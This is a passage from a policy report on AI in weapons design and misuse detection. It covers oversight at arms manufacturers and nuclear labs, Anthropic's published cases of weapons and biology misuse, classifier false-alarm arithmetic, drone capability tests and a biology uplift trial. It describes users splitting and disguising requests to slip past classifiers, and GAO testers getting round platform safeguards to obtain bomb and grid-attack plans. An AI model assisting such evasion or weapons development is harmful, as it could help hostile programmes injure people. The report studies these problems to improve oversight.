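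Where the models run makes the case for oversight inside manufacturers clearer. In October, Lockheed Martin (2025) announced that it would put Google's Gemini models on its own air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Its Skunk Works division, which develops advanced aircraft, has used Meta's open-weight Llama models for flight simulation and training. On air-gapped systems, only the manufacturer can keep records of what engineers ask a model.

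AI is also reaching the factory floor. Lockheed Martin (2025) signed a memorandum with the manufacturer Hadrian in December for an automated cell that would machine and inspect parts at one of its missile sites. American Machinist's *Lockheed Plans Factory-of-the-Future* (2025) adds that the cell will rely on AI and make parts for programmes including the PAC-3 MSE and THAAD interceptors. The memorandum is only a statement of intent, but if one software system guides both the cutting and the measuring, a single mistake could spoil a part and cause the inspection to miss the defect.

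Smaller suppliers can get AI tools from larger ones. X-Bow, which makes solid-fuel rocket motors, is adopting an AI agent on Lockheed's platform to help manage its production data, according to Defence Industry Europe's *X-Bow Systems first to implement Lockheed Martin's secure AI platform*.

### Frontier models in the nuclear weapons laboratories

The US nuclear weapons laboratories used machine learning long before they had chatbots. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory started its Vidya project in 2019 to combine tools for weapons design and for decisions about the existing stockpile. The project includes research on methods that scientists can validate and explain.

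The nuclear weapons laboratories began running general-purpose models on their classified machines in 2025. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that it shares with the other two weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia. One planned use was studying how plutonium ages. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), the model has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. A year into the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the laboratories had increased their use of the models on Venado. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available across Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, when President Trump ordered federal agencies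 to stop using Anthropic's products during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

The clearest public example of AI in the laboratories' design work is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. The laboratories built it under the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to connect government supercomputers with AI. AI helped design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where the sensors went, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. Daniel Turner, who led Sandia's work, explained in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that engineers connected the AI to their simulation programs. When they requested a design, such as a structure that would hold the payload without overheating, the AI ran the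 simulations, compared the results and offered several options.

The laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, work that Sandia would normally expect to take about two years. That is roughly five times faster, but NNSA (2026) describes the project as seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing, so the two speed figures probably measure different things. Neither separates the effect of AI from that of 3D printing, which produced the 11-foot structure in less than six days. In May 2026 the team dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet and recovered one.

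Aires Tide is a demonstrator that Sandia doesn't intend to produce. But NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams (2026), presents it as a template for developing future weapons in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, and expects the Genesis Mission to improve warhead designs. Williams says the laboratories licensed a commercial AI model with guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". The refusals that stop the public from getting help with nuclear weapons therefore can't be the main safeguard at the laboratories. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US national laboratories*, OpenAI promised a selective review of nuclear security uses and advice from its researchers with security clearances. That could help the laboratories decide what to use a model for, but someone still has to check each design.

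Williams also insists that AI only assists the laboratories' experts, who stay responsible for every decision. The effectiveness of that principle depends on what the experts check.

### The checks that already exist

Arms manufacturers have long had procedures for catching bad designs and faulty parts. These procedures apply whether an idea came from a person or an AI model.

The organisation responsible for a design, known as the design authority, has to approve it before the factory uses it. Named engineers sign the drawings and the supporting analysis. Configuration control tracks which version of each part belongs in which weapon and governs how anyone may change it. In the US, the government normally has to approve major changes, such as those that affect the weapon's performance or safety, while the manufacturer can usually approve minor ones itself.

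When the factory makes the first part to a new drawing, staff check it against every requirement on the drawing, a step called first-article inspection. Government quality assurance adds an outside check, which in the United States is mostly the job of the Defense Contract Management Agency. The agency's staff visit suppliers or work at their plants. They review the manufacturer's procedures and examine some of the work, since re-inspecting every part would be impractical.

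Security rules require US contractors to keep controlled technical data on systems that meet federal standards. A company cleared to hold classified information generally also needs a technology control plan if it employs foreign nationals. The plan sets out who may see which data and how the company will prevent other access, for example with locked rooms and separate networks. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that giving a foreign engineer access to a code repository can count as an export, and lists inadequate control plans among the failings that expose companies to enforcement.

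AI assistants make such a plan harder to follow. A tool that can search all of a company's engineering files might show an employee a drawing they are not allowed to open. The company must ensure that the assistant retrieves only what its user may see. The company must also control any model it has trained on restricted data, because the model itself may count as technical data.

### One bracket, from proposal to missile

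Suppose an engineer at a missile manufacturer asks an AI agent to make a metal bracket lighter. The bracket holds a circuit board, and nobody would consider it sensitive. The agent tries several shapes in a simulation program and recommends one that weighs a fifth less. The simulation runs correctly, but the agent has taken the vibration level from an old version of the requirements, and the current level is higher.

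The engineer who signs off the design has the best chance of noticing. An experienced reviewer would check where the vibration level came from, but a busy one might see a neat report in which the bracket passes and approve it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes automation bias, the general tendency of people to defer too much to a computer's conclusions.

Next, someone has to classify the change. Making a small bracket lighter looks minor, so the government may never review it. Configuration staff might notice the outdated requirement if the analysis names the version it used, but they mainly check that the documents are complete and consistent.

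The factory then makes the bracket exactly as drawn. The bracket passes first-article inspection because the inspectors compare it with the drawing, which is wrong. The government's quality staff would find properly signed approvals and a part that meets its specification.

A vibration test of the assembled equipment is the last chance to catch the fault. A weak enough bracket should break in the test, but manufacturers don't always repeat a full test after a minor change. They may argue that the new part is similar enough to one that has already passed. The fault might then appear only in flight, and perhaps only in some of the missiles.

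Unauthorised use of AI is harder to catch than the faulty bracket, because it may leave no defect in the part. The table compares the bracket with two kinds of misuse.

| Check | AI used an outdated requirement | Engineer pastes the drawing into a public chatbot | Employee uses the company's model for an outside client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering sign-off | Caught if the reviewer checks the inputs | Missed | Missed |
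| Configuration control | Sometimes caught | Missed | Missed, since the design never enters the system |
| First-article inspection | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Government quality assurance | Rarely caught | Rarely caught | Rarely caught |
| Data security and technology control plan | Missed | Often caught on a company computer, but not on a personal phone | Caught only if someone reviews the model's logs |
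| Testing | Caught if the manufacturer repeats the test | Missed | Missed |

Factory checks are much better at finding parts that differ from their drawings than at finding drawings that are wrong. This was true before AI. The new problem is that an engineer with an AI agent can propose many more changes, while a reviewer still has to read each one.

### What governments could add

The most useful addition would probably be a log of model use linked to the design record. For each change, the manufacturer would record which model and version the engineer used, which files the model read and what it recommended. The bracket's reviewer could then see that the vibration level came from an old document. If the company discovered the error later, it could search for every other part designed from the same document.

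Some of this information probably exists already. US security rules require contractors to keep audit logs on systems that hold controlled data, but the logs are meant for investigating misuse, and nobody has to link them to a particular drawing. In March, Lockheed Martin (2025) said that its AI platform provides "traceability, reliability, and monitoring", but this is the company's description of its own product and doesn't establish that a government inspector can obtain the records. Linking the records to drawings may also be difficult. The Aires Tide engineers told SIGNAL Media that sharing design files between sites was one of their main challenges, rather than the technology or the mechanical engineering.

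A manufacturer could also allow only approved model versions, testing each one on past engineering problems with known answers before approving it. Aviation offers a precedent. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, developers who want to rely on a tool without checking its output must first show that the tool is dependable enough. Generative AI would have trouble meeting that condition because the same request can produce different answers, so developers would generally have to check its output.

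Approval takes time, and in a war the delay could be dangerous. Hartford Business Journal reported that when false alarms overwhelmed US Navy radar operators during Houthi missile attacks in the Red Sea, Lockheed engineers trained new machine-learning models on the ships' radar data and sent them to the ships within 24 hours. A rule requiring months of testing would have left the crews dealing with the false alarms in the meantime. Any approval system would need an emergency route, with a full review afterwards.

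Independent recalculation means having a second engineer repeat an important calculation, preferably with different software. The engineer has to start from the current requirements, because reusing the AI's input file would reproduce any mistakes in it. Asking the same model to check its own work is a poor substitute for much the same reason. The practice is familiar, since the nuclear weapons laboratories have long reviewed one another's warhead assessments, but it would be far too expensive to apply to every minor part, such as a bracket.

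Inspectors could audit AI use directly. They would choose some design changes at random, ask for the records and have a technical specialist rerun part of the analysis. This would require inspectors who understand simulation and AI as well as paperwork.

No US or EU law appears to impose these measures generally on manufacturers that use AI to design weapons. The closest existing duties are the security logs and, where a contract adopts a standard such as DO-178C, the rules on software tools. *Responsible by Design* (2025), a non-binding report by GC REAIM, an international commission that the Dutch government launched, urges states and companies to build legal and ethical compliance into military AI from the start of development. A government might not need a new law, because it could require these measures in its contracts, as it already does with inspection. That makes logging and audits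 much easier to impose on an arms manufacturer than on an AI company's millions of users.

### Where the rules on military AI stop

Most rules on military AI cover AI that operates inside a weapon or helps someone decide to use it. AI that helped design the weapon mostly falls outside these rules.

In the United States, the main policy is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, and to go through rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing. If an AI model writes guidance code for a missile that the directive covers, those tests apply to the code and may well catch its errors. But the directive, last revised in 2023, doesn't require the manufacturer to record that a model wrote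 the code. It also doesn't cover unguided munitions, such as an unguided artillery shell, even if AI designed them entirely.

Legal weapons reviews have a different purpose, which is to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to make this determination. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Lawyers ask, for instance, whether a weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, or whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. An AI design error would matter to them if it made the weapon wildly inaccurate. They have little reason to ask who or what designed a bracket, and changing the bracket would not normally lead to a new review.

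The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Ending this exemption would have a limited effect on design assistance, because the Act's strictest duties, including automatic logging, apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. A chatbot that helps an engineer draw a part would usually not qualify, even at a company that makes only civilian aircraft.

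The exclusion also doesn't fully separate military AI from civilian law. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* points out that when the same technology serves both markets, civil rules can affect which tools are available to the military. If civilian customers came to expect models with good logs, arms manufacturers would probably get them too. But the manufacturers would still be free to turn logging off unless a contract required it.

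### Secrecy, cost and a shortage of inspectors

Government inspectors with security clearances can already read weapons drawings, so manufacturers have a weak case for withholding detailed design records from them as too secret. Secrecy is a better reason to log carefully, because a complete record of an engineer's questions, failed attempts and corrections could be more useful to a spy than the final drawing, for the same reason that the Livermore physicists' list of public sources was sensitive. The logs would need at least as much protection as the designs. After a fixed period, manufacturers could delete records of exploratory work that never influenced a product.

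Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for everyone outside the government. Legislators and the public have to rely on bodies such as GAO, which can publish conclusions without publishing designs. Foreign governments would learn even less. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that international inspectors couldn't verify limits on military AI, because they would have to see the code actually running on a computer, and a determined state could disguise what that code was for. A government inspecting its own contractor is in a much stronger position because it can demand the code and refuse to pay, but its findings may not reassure a rival.

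Cost is a fair objection to treating every use of AI alike. The same article suggests some features of lower-risk uses in the nuclear field: little is at stake if the AI is wrong, people have time to review the result, there are clear criteria for judging it, and a failure can't spread. The same test would suit ordinary weapons work. Under it, an AI summary of supplier prices would need no special log, the bracket would need a log and a careful sign-off, and software that controls a missile's flight would justify independent recalculation.

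AI should free some of the time needed for checking. Turner said that engineers had been spending "99%" of their time setting up simulations. That number is surely not literal, but even a much smaller saving would leave time for a good deal of checking. Manufacturers under pressure to raise output may prefer to spend the time on more designs, so a government that wants more checking will probably have to require it in the contract.

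The hardest problem is the shortage of inspectors who understand both weapons engineering and AI. Industry can usually pay such people more than a government can. Random sampling would make better use of the inspectors available. If 1% of a manufacturer's AI-assisted changes contained a serious error, a random sample of 300 would include at least one faulty change about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors would still have to recognise the error, and most faulty changes would remain undiscovered. But the sample could show that the manufacturer's own reviewers were letting mistakes through, which would justify a wider search.

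Accredited private auditors could add capacity, though an auditor paid by the manufacturer has a reason to be lenient. Government inspectors also have a conflict of interest, because their employer wants the weapons. Williams describes accelerating the modernisation of the nuclear stockpile and its infrastructure as the administrator's "foremost responsibility", and the administrator's agency also oversees the laboratories that do the work. At least some of the audits should therefore go to people who aren't responsible for meeting delivery dates, such as GAO or an inspector general.

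## Can weapons work be told apart from ordinary engineering?

An AI company usually has to infer from what users type whether they are doing weapons work, whereas a government inspector at a missile factory already knows. The best public evidence on how well companies can infer this comes from Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, which describes six conventional-weapons cases and five biology cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In many of these cases, the wording of a request was a poor guide to its purpose, and facts about the user, the target and the equipment were much better guides.

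### Rockets in Yemen and drones in Russia

The group in northern Yemen had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at very high speed towards its target. The group asked Claude for software that steers and steadies a flying vehicle, hid its purpose, and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but let others through. The group's test launch of a guided rocket apparently failed, and Anthropic has no evidence of a working weapon in the field. Anthropic didn't name the group, but Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, concludes from the context that it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia.

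Much of this software is not specific to weapons. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's blog post about the case, *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), objected that guiding a drone or rocket with a mobile phone is a second-year undergraduate group project. He added that university rocket clubs already build their own control systems from small, cheap computers. A blog comment is weak evidence of how hard the task is, but student clubs and weapons makers do need a lot of the same code. The overlap does not extend to code for homing in on a target, which few student rockets need.

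In Russia, a small team of freelancers used Claude to write and test software for a swarm of explosive drones. The drones were supposed to share information, find targets with their cameras and decide when to detonate, without a person approving the strike. The project's files made its purpose obvious. The team had trained its image recognition on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted into "enemy" and "friendly", and one of the target categories was "person". Demonstrations repeatedly targeted the same point in Ukraine's Donetsk region. The team had also loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards, so the project had gone beyond simulation. The freelancers claimed that Russia's Ministry of Defence and other state bodies funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this.

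### Documents, targeting software and purchases

One user in China had Claude draft a specification for a fire-control system that aims an anti-torpedo weapon and times its response, along with a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Claude reviewed each draft as a hostile expert would, so that the user could improve the next one. The documents were plainly about a weapon, so the more important question was who wanted it. The user claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but the specification was in Chinese and was meant to win approval from a Chinese defence manufacturer. Anthropic believes the weapon was meant for the Chinese navy but couldn't tie the work to a particular organisation.

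Another user in China built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and took them through 12 versions. The software calculated what an opponent's radars could detect and ranked targets by value and vulnerability. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. Account data and content that Anthropic's safeguards had flagged linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences.

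The remaining two cases involved research and purchasing, not weapons software. A user in China, who claimed to lead a three-person team of defence intelligence writers, asked Claude about directed-energy weapons, which damage their targets with microwaves or other radiation. Over dozens of sessions, the user tried to identify from public sources a component of one such weapon and the company that supplied it. The purpose emerged from the briefings Claude was drafting, which were for restricted circulation among senior party, military or security officials.

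The Russian buyer, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, wanted German instruments for measuring magnetic fields, several thousand solar wafers for spacecraft and oxygen equipment for aircrews. The manager said the instruments were for civilian biomedical work, but in briefings to a director described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Some orders cited contracts with Russian defence customers. For others, Anthropic couldn't establish whether the customer had any connection to the military or the government. The work also included a contract to build a hospital for a National Guard unit, which shows how mixed a defence supplier's business can be.

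The Yemeni case is the only one in which Anthropic describes blocking requests. In the other five, it mainly responded by banning the accounts, after Claude had already done much of the work.

### What gave the purpose away

The table compares each case with lawful work that could produce similar requests.

| Case | Similar lawful work | Main clues |
|---|---|---|
| Guided rockets, Yemen | Student rocketry | Hardware (a test launch) and history across sessions |
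| Drone swarm, Russia | Search-and-rescue drones | Target and hardware |
| Anti-torpedo system, China | A licensed manufacturer's bid | End user |
| Air-defence suppression, China | Radar planning, military research | Target and end user |
| Directed-energy research, China | Defence journalism | End user |
| Procurement, Russia | Any purchasing office | End user and history across sessions |

Some of these cases were harder to recognise as weapons work than others. Flight-control code and requests for quotes look like ordinary business, but a fire-control specification and software that ranks air-defence sites for attack do not. Claude helped with the last two anyway, perhaps because Anthropic hadn't yet introduced its classifiers for conventional weapons. If so, part of the problem was that the safeguards didn't cover this kind of work, which is easier to fix than the problem of weapons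 work that nobody can recognise from the text.

The clues may also look more reliable than they are, because every published case contains one. Investigators can't publish cases they didn't notice, and more careful users presumably leave fewer clues. If the Russian freelancers had used unlabelled practice footage and a fictional map, Anthropic might never have found them or included the case in its report.

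Google has run into the same difficulty with hackers. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean group that used Gemini to look up defence companies, technical job roles and salaries. A recruiter might ask the same questions, but this group poses as recruiters to approach people in the defence industry. Google also found malware with a fixed request to Gemini for computer code, and judged that the request was unlikely to seem malicious to anyone who didn't know about the malware.

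### Why the biology cases stayed ambiguous

The classifier worked as Anthropic intended in two of the five biology cases. It blocked the grant application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. It also kept the bird flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, although the researcher still exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks.

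The other three cases got through. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole orthopoxvirus application in about an hour. The venom and toxin projects mostly got through by design, because the classifier targets known weapons. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to describe a toxin and viral proteins vaguely in quarterly progress reports. Such vagueness could be a sign of a weapons programme, but scientists also hide details to protect unpublished results.

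Anthropic could not establish what any of these researchers intended. The chikungunya application appeared to come from civilian scientists, but the experiments were planned for a military institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone planned to turn the results into a weapon. He still found it concerning that a military institution was doing this research, which is reasonable, although armies also develop vaccines for their soldiers. Later project documents described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. It is unclear from the wording alone whether the research had changed or only its description.

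Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples" of state-sponsored biological weapons developers using leading AI models, according to Volz. Anthropic calls the users working scientists and doesn't claim that they meant harm. The published evidence supports Anthropic's more cautious description, because it shows people hiding who they were and doing research that could help a weapons programme, but doesn't show that one existed.

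Anthropic banned the accounts anyway because it judged that missing a real weapons project could be catastrophic. The bans may have interrupted legitimate medical research, and nobody outside the company had a say in the decision. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects that AI companies are having to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. His objection is stronger in biology than in the drone case, because few people would defend the drone project.

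### The 30-day sweep

In a more systematic 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

The search covered only institutions that Anthropic had reason to worry about, and most of what it found was still harmless. Affiliation with such an institution therefore justifies a closer look, but it is weak evidence that someone is building a weapon. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 efforts counted as dual-use, so no rate can be calculated from the search. Among all of a company's users, the share doing weapons work must be far smaller, which makes even an accurate classifier hard to use.

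### Why an accurate classifier still produces false alarms

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations, 100 of which involve weapons work, and its classifier detects 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

The classifier then flags 95 of the 100 weapons conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations is weapons work (95 out of 10,095), even though the classifier labels about 99.9% of all conversations correctly.

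Detecting more of the weapons work would barely change this, because a classifier that caught all 100 conversations would still raise 10,000 false alarms. Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more, but the rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before real and false alarms were equally common. Tests with a few hundred prompts, such as the one for Anthropic's nuclear classifier, are far too small to measure a rate that low.

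The effect of false alarms depends on how the company handles flagged conversations. If it blocks them all, it interrupts about 10,000 harmless ones, many of them probably from engineers, chemists and students whose subjects resemble weapons work. If staff review every flag, at ten minutes each, one person would need about 42 working weeks. Criminals can also exploit false alarms. Ynetnews' *Google* reports that one group deliberately set off the weapons safeguards of AI security scanners, which could then refuse to examine the group's malicious code.

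### What a second check changes

A company can reduce false alarms by checking the account behind each flagged conversation before it acts. An automated system or an analyst would look at where the user connects from, what else the user has been working on and whether the account is linked to others. The table shows the results for a hypothetical check that confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms either 1% or 10% of the false alarms.

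| Method | Weapons conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share that is weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| With a good account check (1% wrongly confirmed) | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| With a weaker account check (10% wrongly confirmed) | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |

With the good check, investigators have fewer than 200 conversations to examine, and nearly half are really about weapons. However, the company misses 14 weapons conversations instead of five. For most weapons that seems worthwhile, since nobody can properly investigate 10,000 alarms. For a pathogen that could start a pandemic, a company might prefer to block conversations before investigating them and accept the complaints, which is roughly what Anthropic does with its biological classifier.

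The second check helps only if it uses information that the classifier didn't have, because rereading the same conversation would tend to repeat the same mistake. An alternative that takes little computation is to count how often the classifier flags each account. If each harmless conversation has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, someone with 20 of them has only about a one-in-a-million chance of three or more flags. But counting flags would pick out aerospace engineers along with weapons makers, because false alarms are more common for some people than for others. A rocket club might discuss guidance every week, and if the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of its conversations, the chance of at least three flags in 20 would be about one in three.

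A single account's history can also make weapons developers look harmless. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone developers, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. The useful information was the connection between the accounts, which a company can find only if it keeps records long enough and compares them.

For biology, Anthropic has concluded that it needs to know more about users and their institutions, and to retain enough data to notice misuse. The same seems true of flight software. A verified employer or a named university club would quickly clear many false alarms, so staff could focus on accounts whose owners had hidden their location or given a false employer. The company could ask for these details only after a conversation had been flagged and the account check hadn't settled the matter, so drone hobbyists wouldn't all have to prove their innocence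 in advance.

### How far one company's cases can be trusted

Almost all of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which chose which cases to publish. It presents them as the most notable and novel threats it found and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they show little about what most weapons-related misuse looks like.

Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It has published no comparable count for weapons, so outsiders can't calculate what share of users do weapons work, what share of those users Anthropic catches, or how many lawful engineers it has banned by mistake.

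Anthropic says it found most of the weapons cases through internal investigations but doesn't explain what prompted those investigations, so the cases can't show how well its automated systems would have done alone. All six cases come from China, Russia and Yemen, which may reflect where the company looks as much as where the misuse happens. A weapons developer in a country that Anthropic serves would not have needed to disguise their location.

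The attributions are Anthropic's own too. Critics complained about this after an earlier report on a Chinese hacking campaign. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who objected that the company hadn't given defenders any technical indicators or hints about attribution. The September report improves on this for hacking by including indicators that other companies can look for, but in the weapons cases readers mostly have to accept Anthropic's assessment of who the users were. Anthropic does say where it couldn't confirm a customer or a source of funding.

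### What other companies and governments have published

The threat reports OpenAI has published since February 2024 focus on misuse other than weapons design. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025, and gives state repression, scams, hacking and covert influence as examples. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that posted propaganda about American technology policy.

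The closest thing to a count from OpenAI came through the press. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in summer 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. This figure still has no denominator, and an open question about a poison is much easier to recognise than a missile's software split into innocent-looking tasks. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report might provide better figures.

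Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found that Iranian hacking groups had used Gemini to research drone models, Israel's missile defences and ways to jam F-35 fighter jets. These are the closest cases to weapons work that Google has reported, but none amounted to designing a weapon, and a student of military affairs could have asked many of the same questions. Google's September 2026 update was again about hacking and influence operations, judging by Ynetnews' account.

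The older reports may lack weapons cases because the models weren't useful enough. Klein argues in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models a year earlier were worse at improving drone or missile software. That can't fully explain the more recent reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may rely on different models at different stages, and Anthropic says it warned other companies when weapons developers were also using their platforms. So at least some of Anthropic's competitors have probably had weapons developers among their users, whether or not they have published anything about it.

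Governments have published even less. UN panels and other investigators can examine a recovered drone, but they can't normally see the AI conversations that helped someone design it. GAO's covert test of four AI platforms appears to be the closest government equivalent. But GAO's own staff played the attackers, so the test doesn't measure how many real attackers there are or how often companies mistake ordinary engineers for attackers.

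## How much does AI help add to a weapons programme?

Weapons developers have clearly used AI, but that doesn't show how much they gained from it. Several groups have published numbers that seem to answer this question, but the numbers come from three kinds of measurement that people often confuse. A capability test measures what a model can do alone. A safeguard test measures what information a model will give to someone who shouldn't have it. An uplift study compares people who have the model with similar people who have only the other available tools, so it is the only one of the three that measures what AI adds.

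### What models will tell people

GAO covertly tested the safeguards of four AI platforms. Two supplied information for building a bomb, and the other two for attacking the electrical grid. Safeguards reacted in every case, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but GAO's staff got around them with common techniques. Although the information wasn't new, each platform turned it into a plan in less than 12 hours, which GAO contrasts with the weeks or months it might otherwise take. The time saved seems like uplift, but measuring it properly would require a second team doing the same work without AI.

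The Law Reform Institute's export test has a similar limit, since the models gave out what was probably technical data but nobody tried to build anything with it.

### What models can do alone

The best public capability tests for conventional weapons are the simulated drone tests that Anthropic published in September 2026. It tested four of its own models and Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. The models wrote and revised flight software for three tasks, in wind and with imperfect sensors:

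- **Reaching a vehicle.** The drone started a few hundred metres away, with the vehicle marked in the first camera image. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each of nine settings, or 540 launches in all.
- **Dropping a payload.** The model had to find the target itself. A flight succeeded if its typical miss was within five metres.
- **Flying with unreliable GPS.** After 12 practice flights, Anthropic measured how close the drone came to its destination on five new ones.

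The table gives success rates for the first two tasks.

| Task and setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a parked, visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Reach a vehicle at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Reach a vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop on a still, marked target | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all | 83% | 92% |
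| Drop on a moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Missed most |
| Drop on a weaving target in gusts | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

On the navigation task, every model except Sonnet 5 typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination when GPS worked. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres away, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 ended more than 100 metres away. No model succeeded in the hardest setting, where the GPS signal was false.

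The 20% overall figure for Opus 5 depends on how many hard settings Anthropic chose to include, so it doesn't predict the result of a typical flight. Each setting's rate for reaching a vehicle comes from 60 launches but only five separate attempts to write the software, so one lucky attempt could raise it considerably. The rate also includes early launches of unfinished code. A weapons developer would care only about the final version, which may have performed better than the average launch.

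The simulation probably made some of the work too easy, because its camera images were much simpler than real ones and it left out some of the ways real hardware fails. But it made other parts harder, since camouflage hides a vehicle better in the simulator than outdoors and real drones can carry better cameras. The models also worked alone, and Anthropic thinks a human partner could have corrected many of the weaker models' mistakes. If so, Kimi K3 would be more useful to a real engineer than its 15% score indicates. The scores are therefore a reasonable lower bound on what a person and a model could achieve together in the simulator, but not on how well the drone would fly outdoors.

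Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't measure uplift directly. Without scores from human engineers on the same tasks, it's unclear whether an 80% success rate is far beyond what a small group could manage or something a good hobbyist could match in a few weeks.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on how much AI helps comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could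 add when those filters weren't blocking answers.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to choose. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

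The trial found no significant benefit from AI, but this is only weak evidence that there was no benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and users.

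The main reason not to apply this result to today's AI is that the trial used older models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 only in the last weeks. AI developers have released several generations since. The researchers warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, a finding that may last longer. It fits the argument about tacit knowledge, because a video can show how an experienced person handles the equipment. Future models may get better at conveying such knowledge, for example by watching users through a camera and commenting as they work.

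The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. A covert group would have to do both, so the success rates probably overstate what a novice could achieve alone. It is unclear whether AI's share of the work would be larger or smaller with these steps included, since a model could help with purchasing too.

### Why computer work gives a different answer

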